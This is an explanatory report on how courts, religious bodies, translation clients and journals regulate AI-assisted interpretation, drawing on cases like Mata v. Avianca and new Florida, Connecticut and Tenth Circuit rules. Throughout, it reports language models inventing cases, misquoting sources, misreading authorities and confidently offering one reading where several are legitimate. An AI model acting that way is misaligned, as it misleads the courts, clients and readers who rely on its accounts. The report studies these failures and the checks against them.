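# How Lawyers, Clergy, Translators and Historians Are Setting Rules for AI-Assisted Interpretation

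## What is interpretive work, and why does using AI for it call for rules?

Lawyers, clergy, translators and historians spend much of their working time explaining to others what texts mean. Since ChatGPT's release in late 2022, members of all four professions have used large language models (LLMs) for parts of that work. LLMs are programs that learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and use them to generate new text. These professionals use them to summarise judgments, outline sermons, draft translations and transcribe old handwriting. Courts, religious bodies, translation clients and academic journals are now deciding how much they may rely on LLMs, what they must disclose about that use, and which tasks people must do themselves.

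Interpretive work produces reasoned claims about what a text means. Much of it concerns authoritative texts, which a community treats as binding, like a statute or a scripture, or as primary evidence, like an archival document. A town bans vehicles from its park, and a lawyer has to argue whether the ban covers an ambulance. A minister preaching on "This is my body", Jesus's words at the Last Supper, must decide how literally to take "is", a question that has divided churches since the Reformation. A translator putting "Are you coming?" into French must choose between the familiar *tu* and the formal *vous*, though the English doesn't indicate which. A historian finds a letter with a hole after the words "I cannot" and proposes "pay" as the missing word, because the writer had complained of debts a month earlier.

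No reference book settles these questions, so the interpreter has to give reasons, and those reasons draw on more than the words in dispute. According to *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (Razeghi, 2026), Friedrich Schleiermacher's theory of interpretation centres on the idea that reading is circular, because a reader understands each part through the whole and the whole through its parts. Communities also differ over which texts bind them. *FaithfulBench* (2026), a test of the religious counsel that AI models give, divides Protestantism into seven traditions, each with its own authoritative texts, such as the Book of Concord for Lutherans and the Westminster Standards for the Reformed. It includes answers to the same everyday pastoral questions drawn from each tradition's texts, and the concrete advice matched on 78 percent of the questions, even among churches that separated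 centuries ago. But a reader who sees only one answer cannot tell from it whether the traditions agree on that question.

### Four kinds of error

An invented case can illustrate all the errors that matter here. A merchant gives a town a library in 1891. One clause of the deed reads, "The reading room shall be open to all residents." Another, in the part about lending books, reads, "No fee shall be taken." More than a century later, the library charges for the reading room, and a student who lives in the town only during term asks for free entry. The librarian asks an AI model whether the student is entitled to it.

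The answer might rest on a supplementary deed of 1894 that promises free entry, when no such deed exists. Anyone who searches the archive's catalogue will find that a source like this is fabricated, even without understanding the law.

Or the answer might cite the right deed but misquote it as "open, without charge, to all residents". The merchant never wrote "without charge", and anyone can see this by checking the quotation against the deed. Invented sources and false quotations are both fabrications, which many writers call hallucinations.

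That comparison won't catch a misreading. Suppose the answer quotes "No fee shall be taken" word for word and concludes that the reading room must be free. The quotation is accurate, but the clause is about lending books. To catch the mistake, the librarian has to read the clause in context and work out what it covers. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) likewise makes the central test of a legal claim whether the authority licenses the proposition. That depends on jurisdiction, date, forum and the stage of the proceedings as well as on the wording.

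Finally, the model might reply that the student has no claim, because a resident is someone with a permanent home in the town. A lawyer could defend that reading, but could also defend the view that a resident is anyone who lives there now. The librarian may check every sentence of the answer against the deed and find no error, and will notice the problem only by knowing or thinking of the missing reading. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a term has several legitimate interpretations and the model gives only one. Its examples include a model translating a deliberately layered phrase into one fixed expression, which later editions may then copy, and "fatwa engines", chatbots that reduce a plural tradition of Islamic law to a single ruling.

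Court records support part of this ranking. The French lawyer and scholar Damien Charlotin sorts the errors in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions, into fabricated authorities, false quotations and misrepresented authorities. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem notorious, lists ten fabrications, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations, so misreadings appeared from the beginning. In a count by the research site Social Science Space through mid-December 2025, fabricated citations were the most common type. They are also the easiest to catch, so the count may reflect what judges notice more than what models get wrong.

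Controlled tests avoid that difficulty, because the experimenter knows where the errors are. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) took real citations from court opinions and briefs, altered some, and asked fourteen configurations of AI models whether each cited text supported the claim. When the replacement text came from an unrelated document, the models caught 93 to 100 percent of the errors. When Verma kept the right case and changed only the page number, they caught 37 to 61 percent in opinions and 52 to 83 percent in briefs. The models that missed these errors tended to accept a page because it was on the right topic. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) planted errors modelled on real court filings. GPT-5, with search tools, found 95.2 percent of the false quotations and 83.2 percent of the misrepresented holdings. It found only 52.8 percent of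 the wrong page references, but Liu and colleagues attribute much of that shortfall to free legal databases that lack page numbers. Both experiments tested AI checkers, and stronger models have since appeared, so the exact rates will have gone out of date faster than the ranking of which errors are hardest to catch.

Evidence on ambiguity collapse is thinner and more mixed. Sunni Islam has four major schools of law, which Sunnis recognise as equally valid but which sometimes rule differently on the same act. *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026) includes 800 multiple-choice questions in which each of the four options is the correct ruling of one school. Of 26 models, only Claude Opus 4.5 favoured some schools over others by more than chance would explain, after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they ran. But the models had to answer with a single letter,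 so the test could not show whether they would otherwise have mentioned the other three schools' rulings.

In *When AI Is Your Pastor*, Chao (2026) had three AI judges score 14 models' answers to Christian doctrinal and pastoral questions. Without special instructions, the models averaged 88 out of 100 for representing disagreement fairly. One of their most common faults was the opposite of ambiguity collapse. They treated a core doctrine as optional in 54 of 2,198 answers. Chao also tried instructing the models to set out the disagreements among believers. The most common fault then became false claims about sources, again in 54 answers. The numbers are small and AI judges are imperfect, but the results suggest that asking models for more readings can lead them to fabricate.

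### Why fluent answers get past their readers

A catalogue search can expose a fabricated source however well the text is written. But a person has to find misreadings and ambiguity collapse by reading and judging, and fluent writing can sway that judgment. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators recognise fewer errors as answers become more plausible and better written. It also describes earlier findings that people place more trust in longer answers, even when they are less accurate, and in phrases such as "I am sure". Explanations are not a dependable safeguard, since research reviewed in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) found that they increase people's reliance on correct and incorrect answers alike. Showing sources did reduce reliance on wrong answers, but a misreading comes with a real source attached, which protects only readers who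 open it.

A trainee who has not understood a clause tends to write about it vaguely or copy its wording, and an experienced supervisor learns to read those passages more slowly. A model can misread a clause and still write about it as smoothly as it writes the rest of its answer, so the supervisor may not get that warning. The confident tone comes partly from training, which according to Gur-Arieh and colleagues penalises hedging and pushes models toward a single interpretation.

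Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Razeghi distinguishes errors of commission, which involve accepting incorrect advice, from errors of omission, which involve failing to act or check because the machine gave no cue to do so. The librarian who waives the student's fee because of the lending clause makes an error of commission. A librarian who never asks what "resident" might mean, because the answer raised no doubt about it, makes an error of omission.

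Most rules on AI in these professions ask for some mix of disclosure, verification and certification. Disclosure means telling a court, reader, client or congregation that one has used AI, and how. It may prompt the audience to look harder, but it doesn't correct the text. Verification means checking the output against the source instead of judging whether it sounds right. Certification is a signed statement that a named person has done the required checking, with penalties if the statement is false. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes a court rule that requires filings to verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". On a narrow reading, those words cover only fabricated sources and false quotations. Whether they also cover an authority that the filer has misunderstood depends on how one interprets "accurately cited".

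All of these devices depend on a person who is able to check. People can lose that ability, or never acquire it, when a machine does the work that would exercise it, a problem known as deskilling. Bell and Rogers (2025), in *Becoming, Doing, Being*, argue that the danger in law lies in routine tasks such as summarising and drafting. They do not think that generative AI can perform the lawyer's central act of judgment, which is to connect a client's problem to a legal solution. But it can do the routine tasks through which lawyers have traditionally developed that judgment.

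### Who makes the rules, and who can enforce them

A norm is a shared expectation about conduct. Some norms are binding rules with penalties, some are written guidance that members may depart from, and others are unwritten customs that newcomers pick up from colleagues. Bell and Rogers describe the arrangement behind the legal profession's rules as a bargain with the state. Lawyers get a protected field of work and considerable independence, and in return they accept long training, peer supervision, discipline and, if necessary, expulsion. Custom can still diverge from the written rules. In one survey Bell and Rogers cite, 31 percent of law firm professionals were using an AI tool at work that their firm had not officially approved.

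The other three professions lack some or all of this machinery.

| Profession | Who can enforce norms | What they can do | Who might compare the work with its source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Courts; bar regulators | Fine the lawyer, reject the filing, suspend or remove the licence to practise | Opposing counsel, law clerks and the judge |
| Clergy | Bishops, synods or other religious authorities; in some traditions the congregation | Correct the teaching, restrict or remove the minister | Listeners who know the scripture, seldom a formal reviewer |
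| Translation | Clients and employers; bodies that certify translators or audit firms against a standard | Refuse the work or the payment, withdraw certification | A second translator, if the client pays for one |
| History | Journals and publishers; university departments | Reject or retract the article, discipline the scholar | Peer reviewers, and later scholars who consult the same archive |

Law has the strongest enforcement, and courts and the bar can act together. Charlotin records that in *Flowz Digital v. Caroline Dalal*, a 2025 California case, a filing with one fabricated case and two misrepresented ones led to both a monetary sanction and a referral to the bar. Law also has a check that no regulator created. A brief is supposed to argue one side, and the opposing lawyer has every reason to look for its errors and supply the reading it left out. Nobody has that role when a sermon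 is preached. The buyer of a translation often cannot read the original, and a reviewer of a history article will rarely travel to an archive to check one letter. In these fields, a norm against misreading can be clear and still go unenforced because the people with the power to punish an error never see it.

### From supervising juniors to supervising machines

AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for methods that help people supervise AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult to check unaided. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Amodei and colleagues framed the problem in 2016 as how to use limited human oversight effectively, and Bowman and colleagues framed it in 2022 as how to supervise systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the goal as enabling a weaker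 system to reliably supervise a stronger one.

The four professions are a useful test because they supervised other people's interpretations long before they used AI. Partners in law firms review new associates' memos, senior clergy listen to trainees preach, revisers correct junior translators, and doctoral supervisors question their students' use of documents. *Comprehension Audits* reports no known literature on extending human oversight to large volumes of AI output. Professions that are already attempting this, and that have named people answerable for the result, therefore offer evidence that is hard to find elsewhere.

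Seniors have been able to oversee juniors because a junior works slowly enough for them to keep up, can explain afterwards why a passage seemed to mean one thing and not another, and has a career to lose. Models change these conditions. A model can produce a brief with dozens of citations in seconds, and Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations into each document and drew them from less familiar cases, which take longer to verify. For now, supervisors still know how to do the junior's job. An experienced lawyer can read any case a model cites, given the time, and a historian can usually do the same with a letter. These professions are therefore best suited to testing oversight when there is too much work to check. They offer less evidence about overseeing work that is too difficult for the supervisor to judge, apart from cases such as a client commissioning a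 translation from a language nobody in the office can read.

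## What must lawyers now do before they file AI-assisted work?

American lawyers may generally use AI to write a court filing, as long as somebody checks it before it is filed. Courts differ on what must be checked and whether lawyers must disclose that they used AI. Anyone who signs a filing in a Florida state court now vouches that the authorities it cites exist and are cited accurately. From January 1, 2027, the federal appeals court in Denver will also ask for confirmation that the cited decisions support the argument. Courts took more than three years to arrive at this wording, and many began by asking whether the lawyer had used AI at all.

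### From *Mata v. Avianca* to the standing orders

In 2023, two New York lawyers representing an injured airline passenger used ChatGPT to look for cases because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. ChatGPT invented several. When the airline's lawyers and the judge questioned the cases, the two lawyers stood by them and, as Charlotin records, filed supposed copies that ChatGPT had also written. On June 22, 2023, in *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Kevin Castel imposed a single $5,000 penalty on the lawyers and their firm and ordered them to write to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, and he penalized them for refusing to admit the problem as well as for failing to check the cases.

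One of the invented cases then entered the databases that lawyers use to check citations. Castel had attached it to the ruling as an example, with a watermark warning readers not to cite it. According to UNC Law Library, Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, at first included its full text and added links from it to other fake cases. Both removed the text within a few days.

Federal trial judges responded individually, through standing orders, which set out what a judge expects of lawyers in every case. Judge Brantley Starr of Dallas issued one of the first in May 2023, after the fake citations in *Mata* had made the news but before Castel ruled. Under Starr's order, lawyers could certify either that generative AI had drafted no part of a filing or that a person had checked the AI's language against printed law reports or a traditional database. Many later orders, according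 to Browning (2025), required lawyers both to disclose AI use and to certify that they had verified the final product. Shawnee County Courts in Kansas adopted both requirements in *DCR 3.125 Pleadings Using Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), which calls for a notice on the first page of the document.

Some judges ask for more. The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (2025) requires every filing before Judge Nina Wang to state whether its drafters used generative AI. Everyone who helped draft the filing must sign the statement. If AI drafted any of the language, they must also certify that a person reviewed it for accuracy, even if someone later rewrote it. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, reports that a plaintiff challenged what appears to be this order as compelled speech and a violation of due process,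 and that the court rejected both arguments.

### Appeals judges hesitate, and the profession issues advice

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, became the first federal appeals court to propose a certification rule. Filers would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI in drafting, or that all the text it generated had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human" (LawNext, *In First for a U.S. Appeals Court, 5th U.S. Circuit Court Considers*, 2023). The proposal expressly covered legal analysis as well as citations.

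Lawyers objected to the proposal. A commentary in The Texas Lawbook called it well-intentioned but largely redundant, and warned of satellite litigation, or side disputes about the certificate that distract from the case. Many public comments also called it unnecessary, according to UNC Law Library's *Judicial Guidance on the Use of GenAI in Court*. But one lawyer thought it was too weak, because a firm could have ChatGPT write the whole brief and ask a first-year associate to check the citations. In June 2024 the court decided not to adopt the rule, the law firm King & Spalding reported in *US Fifth Circuit Decides Against Its Proposed Rule Amendment on AI Use* (2024).

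The following month the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body, published Formal Opinion 512. The opinion is advisory, because courts and state regulators, not the ABA, discipline lawyers. It applies lawyers' existing duties, including competence, confidentiality and honesty towards courts, to generative AI and adds no new ones. For work outside court, the amount of checking it calls for depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has checked a tool's summaries against a sample of contracts and found them accurate may not need to reread every contract in the set.

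The committee allowed no such shortcut for court filings. Lawyers must review the AI's analysis as well as its citations, and correct misstatements of law, misleading arguments and any failure to include controlling authority. This advice covers misreadings and one cause of ambiguity collapse, the omission of a binding case, which can make a brief look one-sided. None of the 2026 court rules discussed below explicitly requires lawyers to check for omitted controlling authority.

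English judges took a sterner view in June 2025, when the High Court in London dealt with two cases together. In one of them, *Ayinde*, a barrister acting for a homeless man against a London council had cited five cases that did not exist. The barrister denied using AI. The judges, led by Dame Victoria Sharp, concluded that the barrister had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and lied to the court about it. Either would have been serious enough for contempt proceedings, but the court chose not to start them and referred the barrister to the profession's regulator.

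The second case, *Al-Haroun*, involved a solicitor who had relied on legal research the client had done using AI. Eighteen of the 45 citations were to cases that did not exist. The judges concluded that guidance to lawyers alone had not been enough. They listed penalties ranging from a public admonition to referral to the police, and told heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent such filings.

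### What the 2026 rules require

By the spring of 2026, several local courts in Florida had their own orders on AI, with differing disclosure and certification requirements. The Florida Supreme Court called these orders reasonable but replaced them all. Under its May 28 opinion, *In re Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515*, anyone who signs a filing also represents that the authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", as quoted earlier. The same day, in the court's *In re Representations by Signers of Filings* (2026), the chief justice barred lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements. Lower courts may still warn people about AI and regulate its use by their own staff.

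The amended Florida rule does not mention AI, although the opinion explains that AI prompted it. Its new promise about authorities is stricter than the older promise beside it, that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The new promise has no such qualification, so under a literal reading, a lawyer who searched carefully but still gave a wrong page number has broken it. The court must give notice and a hearing before punishing the lawyer, and it may choose not to punish an honest mistake.

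Connecticut's judges kept an explicit reference to AI in their rule. *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, from Mealey's, quotes the new Section 4-9 of the state's Practice Book, which says anyone who uses generative AI to create or edit a filing "shall independently verify all citations, legal authorities or evidence" the AI produced. A signature now also certifies compliance with this section. Connecticut goes further than Florida by including evidence, since Florida's new promise covers only legal authorities. But Connecticut filers represent that they have made "good faith, diligent efforts" to meet their professional duties on AI, which is a promise more about conduct than about the finished document. Under the rule, neither the judge nor the clerk has to check whether a filing complies.

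Section 4-9 defines generative AI by listing products, and the list was already out of date when the rule took effect. It includes Google Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in 2024, and Neeva, a search engine that closed in 2023. The definition is still usable because it adds "and similar technology."

The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court in Denver, published its rule on November 20, 2026, effective January 1, according to its *FRAP and Local Rules*. The fullest account is *Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах* (2026), from the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ. Filers must confirm that a person has checked that every authority exists, that the quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments made from them. The filing must also have a proper purpose, and the case record must support its statements of fact.

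| Court | Who vouches | What they vouch for | Penalties include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida state courts, from June 15, 2026 | Every signer, with or without a lawyer's licence | The authorities exist and the filing cites them accurately | Reprimand, contempt, striking the document, dismissal, costs and legal fees |
| Connecticut state courts, from June 2026 | Every signer; the duty to verify falls on people who used generative AI | The filer has independently verified the citations, authorities and evidence that AI produced | Losing the case through a nonsuit (for a plaintiff) or a default judgment (for a defendant) |
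| Tenth Circuit, from January 1, 2027 | Lawyers and people representing themselves | A person has checked that authorities exist, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments | Losing the affected argument, striking the document, losing the appeal, fines, the opponent's legal fees, professional discipline |

The differences matter most for misreadings. Suppose a lawyer for the student in the library example cites a real decision about lending fees to show that the reading room must be free. The case name, page and quotation are all correct. The lawyer has arguably kept Florida's new promise, so a court would have to turn to the older promise about good grounds, which depends on what the lawyer knew or believed. In Denver the certificate would be false, because nobody could have properly confirmed that the decision supports the argument. In Connecticut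 the outcome would depend on what verifying an authority involves. A lawyer there who faced possible sanctions in federal court took the demanding view that every paraphrase must be faithful to its source and every parenthetical (the short note after a citation that summarises a case) must be "a fair statement of what the authority holds or supports".

### From disclosing a tool to vouching for a result

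Disclosure orders require lawyers to say how they wrote a filing, while Florida's rule covers only whether its citations are correct. *Ayinde* shows that how a filing was written can be hard to determine. The judges never established whether the barrister had used AI, and did not need to, because the cases were fake either way. Sawicki (2025), in *Conn. Judges Add 'No-Tolerance' AI Warnings To New Dockets*, reports that federal judges in Connecticut reasoned similarly, and that their warning about invented arguments and citations applies whether or not a lawyer used AI.

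Even honest lawyers may find it hard to say whether they used generative AI. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn examined American cases in which lawyers had filed suspected AI errors. She reports that the tools involved included the writing assistants Grammarly and ProWritingAid, in one case each. A lawyer who runs a finished brief through a grammar checker may not think of that as using generative AI. A promise about citations covers that lawyer whether or not the checker counts as generative AI.

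Florida's judges gave a more practical reason: lawyers working across the state faced inconsistent obligations. But a result-based rule doesn't help a busy judge decide which briefs to check more closely, whereas a first-page notice identifies at least some of them.

The shift from disclosure to verification is far from complete. New York's statewide rule of June 2026, as LexBlog describes it, requires lawyers who use AI to verify their filings but not to disclose that use. The federal Northern District of Texas still requires disclosure on the first page, under its own heading, and Yeary (2026) notes that a judge there may also ask which parts the AI prepared. The Tenth Circuit's position is less clear. *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) describes mandatory review of filings that use AI, but it also describes a certificate covering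 all cited authorities without limiting it to those filings. If only AI users have to certify, filers there will still need to decide what counts as using AI.

### Who gets caught, and are there fewer cases?

Most evidence of the scale of the problem comes from Charlotin's database. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, plus a few in which the court did not confirm the use of AI. It excludes mere allegations by an opponent and fake citations with no link to AI. It also misses errors that nobody noticed or that a court dealt with without writing a decision.

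Two commercial databases provide a rough check on Charlotin's count, which stood at 1,058 American cases in early June 2026. UNC Law Library found that Lexis had put a warning on 889 decisions that discussed or cited suspected AI fabrications, and Westlaw had put one on 797. The three collections use different criteria, so some difference is expected, but all three totals are somewhere near a thousand.

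People representing themselves account for about 60 percent of Charlotin's American cases. Pfefferkorn studied the lawyers in 114 cases up to October 2025. Half of the firms were solo practices, another 40 percent had between two and 25 lawyers, and two firms had more than a thousand. The plaintiff's side was responsible in 56 percent of the cases and the defendant's in 31 percent. Small firms make up a large part of the American profession, so their share of these cases doesn't mean their lawyers are much more careless. Large firms are also more likely to have a junior or a librarian who can check citations before anyone outside sees them. Pfefferkorn points to heavy caseloads and a lack of support staff, both of which existed before AI.

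In December 2025, Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put Charlotin's total at 712 decisions worldwide, about 90 percent of them from that year. By October 2026 it was 2,184. Yet in November, Henderson reported in the ABA Journal that Charlotin had found a fall in cases in 2026 and attributed it to greater awareness and better models. Because a running total can fall only if someone removes entries, its rate of growth is more informative.

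| Period | Growth of the database | Approximate monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 2 or 3 cases a day | 60 to 90 |
| December 2025 | 5 or 6 cases a day | 155 to 185 |
| December 29, 2025 to May 17, 2026 | 743 cases | 160 |
| May 17 to October 2026 | 729 cases | 130 to 160, depending on the date of the October count |

The rate of new cases roughly doubled in the autumn of 2025, then levelled off and may have dropped a little. Even so, that rate is enough to triple the total in ten months.

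The fall could be larger if decisions were counted by the date they were issued. Charlotin adds a decision on finding it, which may be long after the court issued it. About 640 of the decisions in the December count dated from 2025, and the database gained another 1,472 decisions by October. For the courts to have issued fewer such decisions in 2026 than in 2025, more than 416 of those additions would have to be 2025 decisions that Charlotin found late. This is possible, but the number could have declined during 2026 from a peak around the winter even without that many late finds. Sorting the entries by decision date would show whether either decline occurred.

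The number of decisions could fall without lawyers making fewer mistakes. Courts rule weeks or months after a filing, so each month's figures partly reflect earlier filings. Judges may also stop writing at length about a problem that has become routine. And as models invent fewer cases, a larger share of the remaining errors may be misreadings, which are harder to notice.

### Who answers for the error

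Whoever signs a filing is usually responsible for it. In *Mata*, the lawyer who did the research was not admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the filing. The colleague did not check the cases, and Castel penalised both lawyers. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 had long treated a signature as a certification that the legal arguments are sound to the best of the signer's knowledge, after a reasonable inquiry. The rule also normally makes the signer's law firm jointly responsible. Wang's standing order in Colorado goes further and requires a statement from everyone who helped with the draft, including associates whose names would not otherwise appear.

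Supervisors have duties even when they never see the brief. In Opinion 512, the ABA committee advised managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and supervising lawyers to make reasonable efforts, including training, to see that people follow them. The judges in *Ayinde* went further and asked the regulator to consider whether those responsible for the barrister's training had supervised it properly. They also warned that in future cases the court would ask whether the leaders of a firm or chambers had met their own responsibilities.

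Many American courts require lawyers from another state to work with a locally admitted lawyer. These local counsel are in a harder position because they may do little more than file documents and advise on local practice. In one Delaware case, a brief cited authorities invented by AI. According to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a federal magistrate judge found that all three lawyers on the brief had violated rules of professional conduct, but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them. The local lawyer had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. The late draft did not excuse the local lawyer from the duty to check it, though the lateness and the lawyer's candour seem to have helped the lawyer avoid a sanction.

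The Tenth Circuit will be able to sanction the lawyer who signed the filing, the client, or both, and a party can lose an argument or the whole appeal. People without a lawyer already run that risk. In one employment case, the Tenth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a self-represented woman's claims and said that, in the alternative, it was dismissing her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI in filings.

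### Did courts need new rules?

That dismissal supports the main objection to the new rules, because the Tenth Circuit did not need a new certificate to impose it. The court did not need one in February 2026 either, when it ordered a Maryland lawyer to pay $1,000 and sent its decision to the state's disciplinary authorities (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors*, 2026). In 2025 a federal court in Colorado sanctioned two lawyers under Rule 11 over one brief with nearly thirty defective citations (Barnes & Thornburg, *Court Sanctions Attorneys for Submitting Brief with AI-Generated False Citations*, 2025). Connecticut lawyers saw their state's draft rule as a natural extension of what they already had to do (DeRosa, *Conn.'s Proposed AI Rule Not A Shock To Attys*, 2026).

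The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, agreed that lawyers already had to check their filings, but said the court kept seeing AI-assisted documents that nobody had properly checked, according to remarks to Reuters summarised in InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). Few people objected. РАПСИ reports that the court received only a handful of comments, unlike the Fifth Circuit two years earlier. Florida's judges had a different reason for their rule, which mainly replaced existing local rules. They included an express power to impose sanctions so that nobody would doubt that courts still had it.

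The objectors are largely right about lawyers' legal duties. The new rules add the most for people who represent themselves, many of whom have never heard of Rule 11. A certificate that lists the checks shows them what to do before they file. It also gives lawyers less room to argue about what a reasonable inquiry involves, and Denver's wording includes misreadings among the things to check for.

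There is much less evidence that certificates prevent errors. Standing orders spread from 2023, yet the number of cases still rose steeply in 2025. Pfefferkorn expects some lawyers will certify that they understand AI's unreliability and then file a flawed brief anyway. Financial penalties may work better. In April 2025 a federal judge in New York put typical sanctions at $1,500 to $5,000. By December, Bloomberg Government was reporting a $15,500 fine in Oregon and an order in Illinois for a firm and one of its partners to pay $59,500 to the opposing firm that had found the fake citations. Such payments reward opponents for checking, which may matter more than the size of the fine. But an opponent has to spot the error first, and in most of the American cases the person who made it had no lawyer and may have little money to pay.

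## May a judge ask a model what a law means?

American federal judges may ask a language model what a law means, and one of them has done so in two published opinions. In guidance circulated in 2025, the federal judiciary warned judges against letting AI make their decisions but allowed them to experiment with it. But most of the researchers who have tested the models' answers doubt that they are good evidence of meaning.

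### What judges mean by "ordinary meaning"

When a statute or contract leaves a word undefined, American courts usually presume it means what an ordinary reader would take it to mean. The word "resident" in the library deed raises this kind of question. The presumption matters most to textualists, judges who hold that a law means what its words would communicate to an ordinary reader. According to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), every current Supreme Court justice is a textualist when interpreting statutes, though they follow different versions of the theory.

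Textualists mostly treat ordinary meaning as partly a matter of fact, so a judge can look for evidence of it. Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that the most useful method might be to poll a hundred ordinary speakers of English. Judges rarely have such a poll and have relied on dictionaries and on canons, which are rules of thumb about how people write. One canon holds that a general word at the end of a list covers only things like those listed. Some judges now also search corpora, large databases of text, to see how writers use a word. Language models appeal to judges who already look for this kind of evidence, because a model was trained on far more English than any corpus search returns.

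### A trampoline and a gun

James Snell, a contractor, installed a ground-level trampoline in a family's back yard. He dug a pit, built a concrete-block wall to hold back the soil and capped the wall with wood. A friend's daughter allegedly hit her face on the wood. Snell's insurance covered "landscaping", and the insurer argued that the job didn't count. In May 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, ruled for the insurer without deciding what "landscaping" means. It relied instead on Snell's insurance application, where he had ticked "no" when asked about building playground equipment.

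Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance* but wrote a separate opinion, called a concurrence, about the word "landscaping". After hours with dictionaries, he had a clerk ask ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. The response defined it as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, and included paths and fences as well as plants. When ChatGPT was asked whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted, its answer was yes. Google's Bard produced a similar definition but a more equivocal answer about the trampoline. Newsom had first thought the idea of consulting a model ludicrous, but now called himself "a pretty firm 'maybe'".

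Newsom returned to the question that September in *United States v. Deleon*. A robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, taken the money and left within about a minute. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a longer sentence if a robber "physically restrained" anyone, and the court upheld the increase because its earlier decisions required it to. Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of the phrase and then asked Claude twice. Claude's two answers differed slightly, which troubled him, so he put the question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini ten times each, in a new chat every time. The wording varied across the 30 answers, but they repeatedly mentioned bodily contact or a tangible object.

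Newsom treated such answers as evidence mainly because of the models' training data, which he took to range from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. He reasoned that a model that has learned to predict all that text should reflect how ordinary people use words. He added that models can take account of context, that anyone can afford them, and that a judge can publish the question and the full answer. Judges who use dictionaries seldom explain why they chose one over another. He conceded that models produce false information and don't capture speech that never reaches the internet, and he wanted them to supplement dictionaries rather than replace them.

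In both cases the models' answers favored the side that lost. They suggested that the trampoline might well be landscaping and that a robber who touches nobody has not physically restrained anyone, but the insurer and the government won on other grounds. So no litigant has won or lost because of Newsom's chats. Both times, he was reassured that the answers matched his own impression. He knew the danger of trusting a definition for that reason, but agreement with a view the judge already holds is weak evidence. A case in which the models contradicted him would have shown more about how much weight he gives them.

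Judge Joshua Deahl of the District of Columbia's highest court soon went further, in his dissent in *Ross v. United States* (2025). The majority had overturned a conviction for leaving a dog in a car on a hot day, for lack of proof that this would harm the dog. Deahl argued that the danger was common knowledge. He reported that ChatGPT gave a plain yes when asked whether an hour and twenty minutes in a car at 98 degrees Fahrenheit was harmful, but said "it depends" about a German shepherd left outdoors in the cold. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) observes that this was a question about the world, not the meaning of a word. A party would normally have to prove such a fact with evidence that the other side could contest.

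### Generative interpretation

Newsom drew on the work of law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman, who coined the term "generative interpretation" for using language models to interpret legal texts. They focus on contracts. Courts have long argued over whether to read a contract alone, which costs less and is fairly predictable, or to hear evidence about its background, which may bring them closer to what the parties meant. Arbel and Hoffman think a model could offer some of the benefits of both approaches, since it can process the whole contract and the supporting documents and answer in seconds.

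One of Arbel and Hoffman's examples is a dispute over a prenuptial agreement that counted the years of marriage up to "the time a Petition for Dissolution of Marriage is filed". They gave the agreement to an OpenAI model called Davinci-003 and asked which filing counts if a spouse files a petition, withdraws it, and files another a few years later. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to each possible next word, and they looked at those probabilities rather than relying on a single written reply. At the point where the model had to name the filing, "second" had a probability of 94.72 percent and "first" 0.68 percent.

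They warn readers not to take such figures literally, but they consider it informative whether the probability rises or falls as the model receives more evidence. They also present models as tools for judges with little time and money, not as robot judges. Arbel describes another use in a royalties case, *Ellington v. EMI*, where the models suggested that "other affiliates" could include companies that did not yet exist. This answer served as a check on judges who were too sure of the opposite reading.

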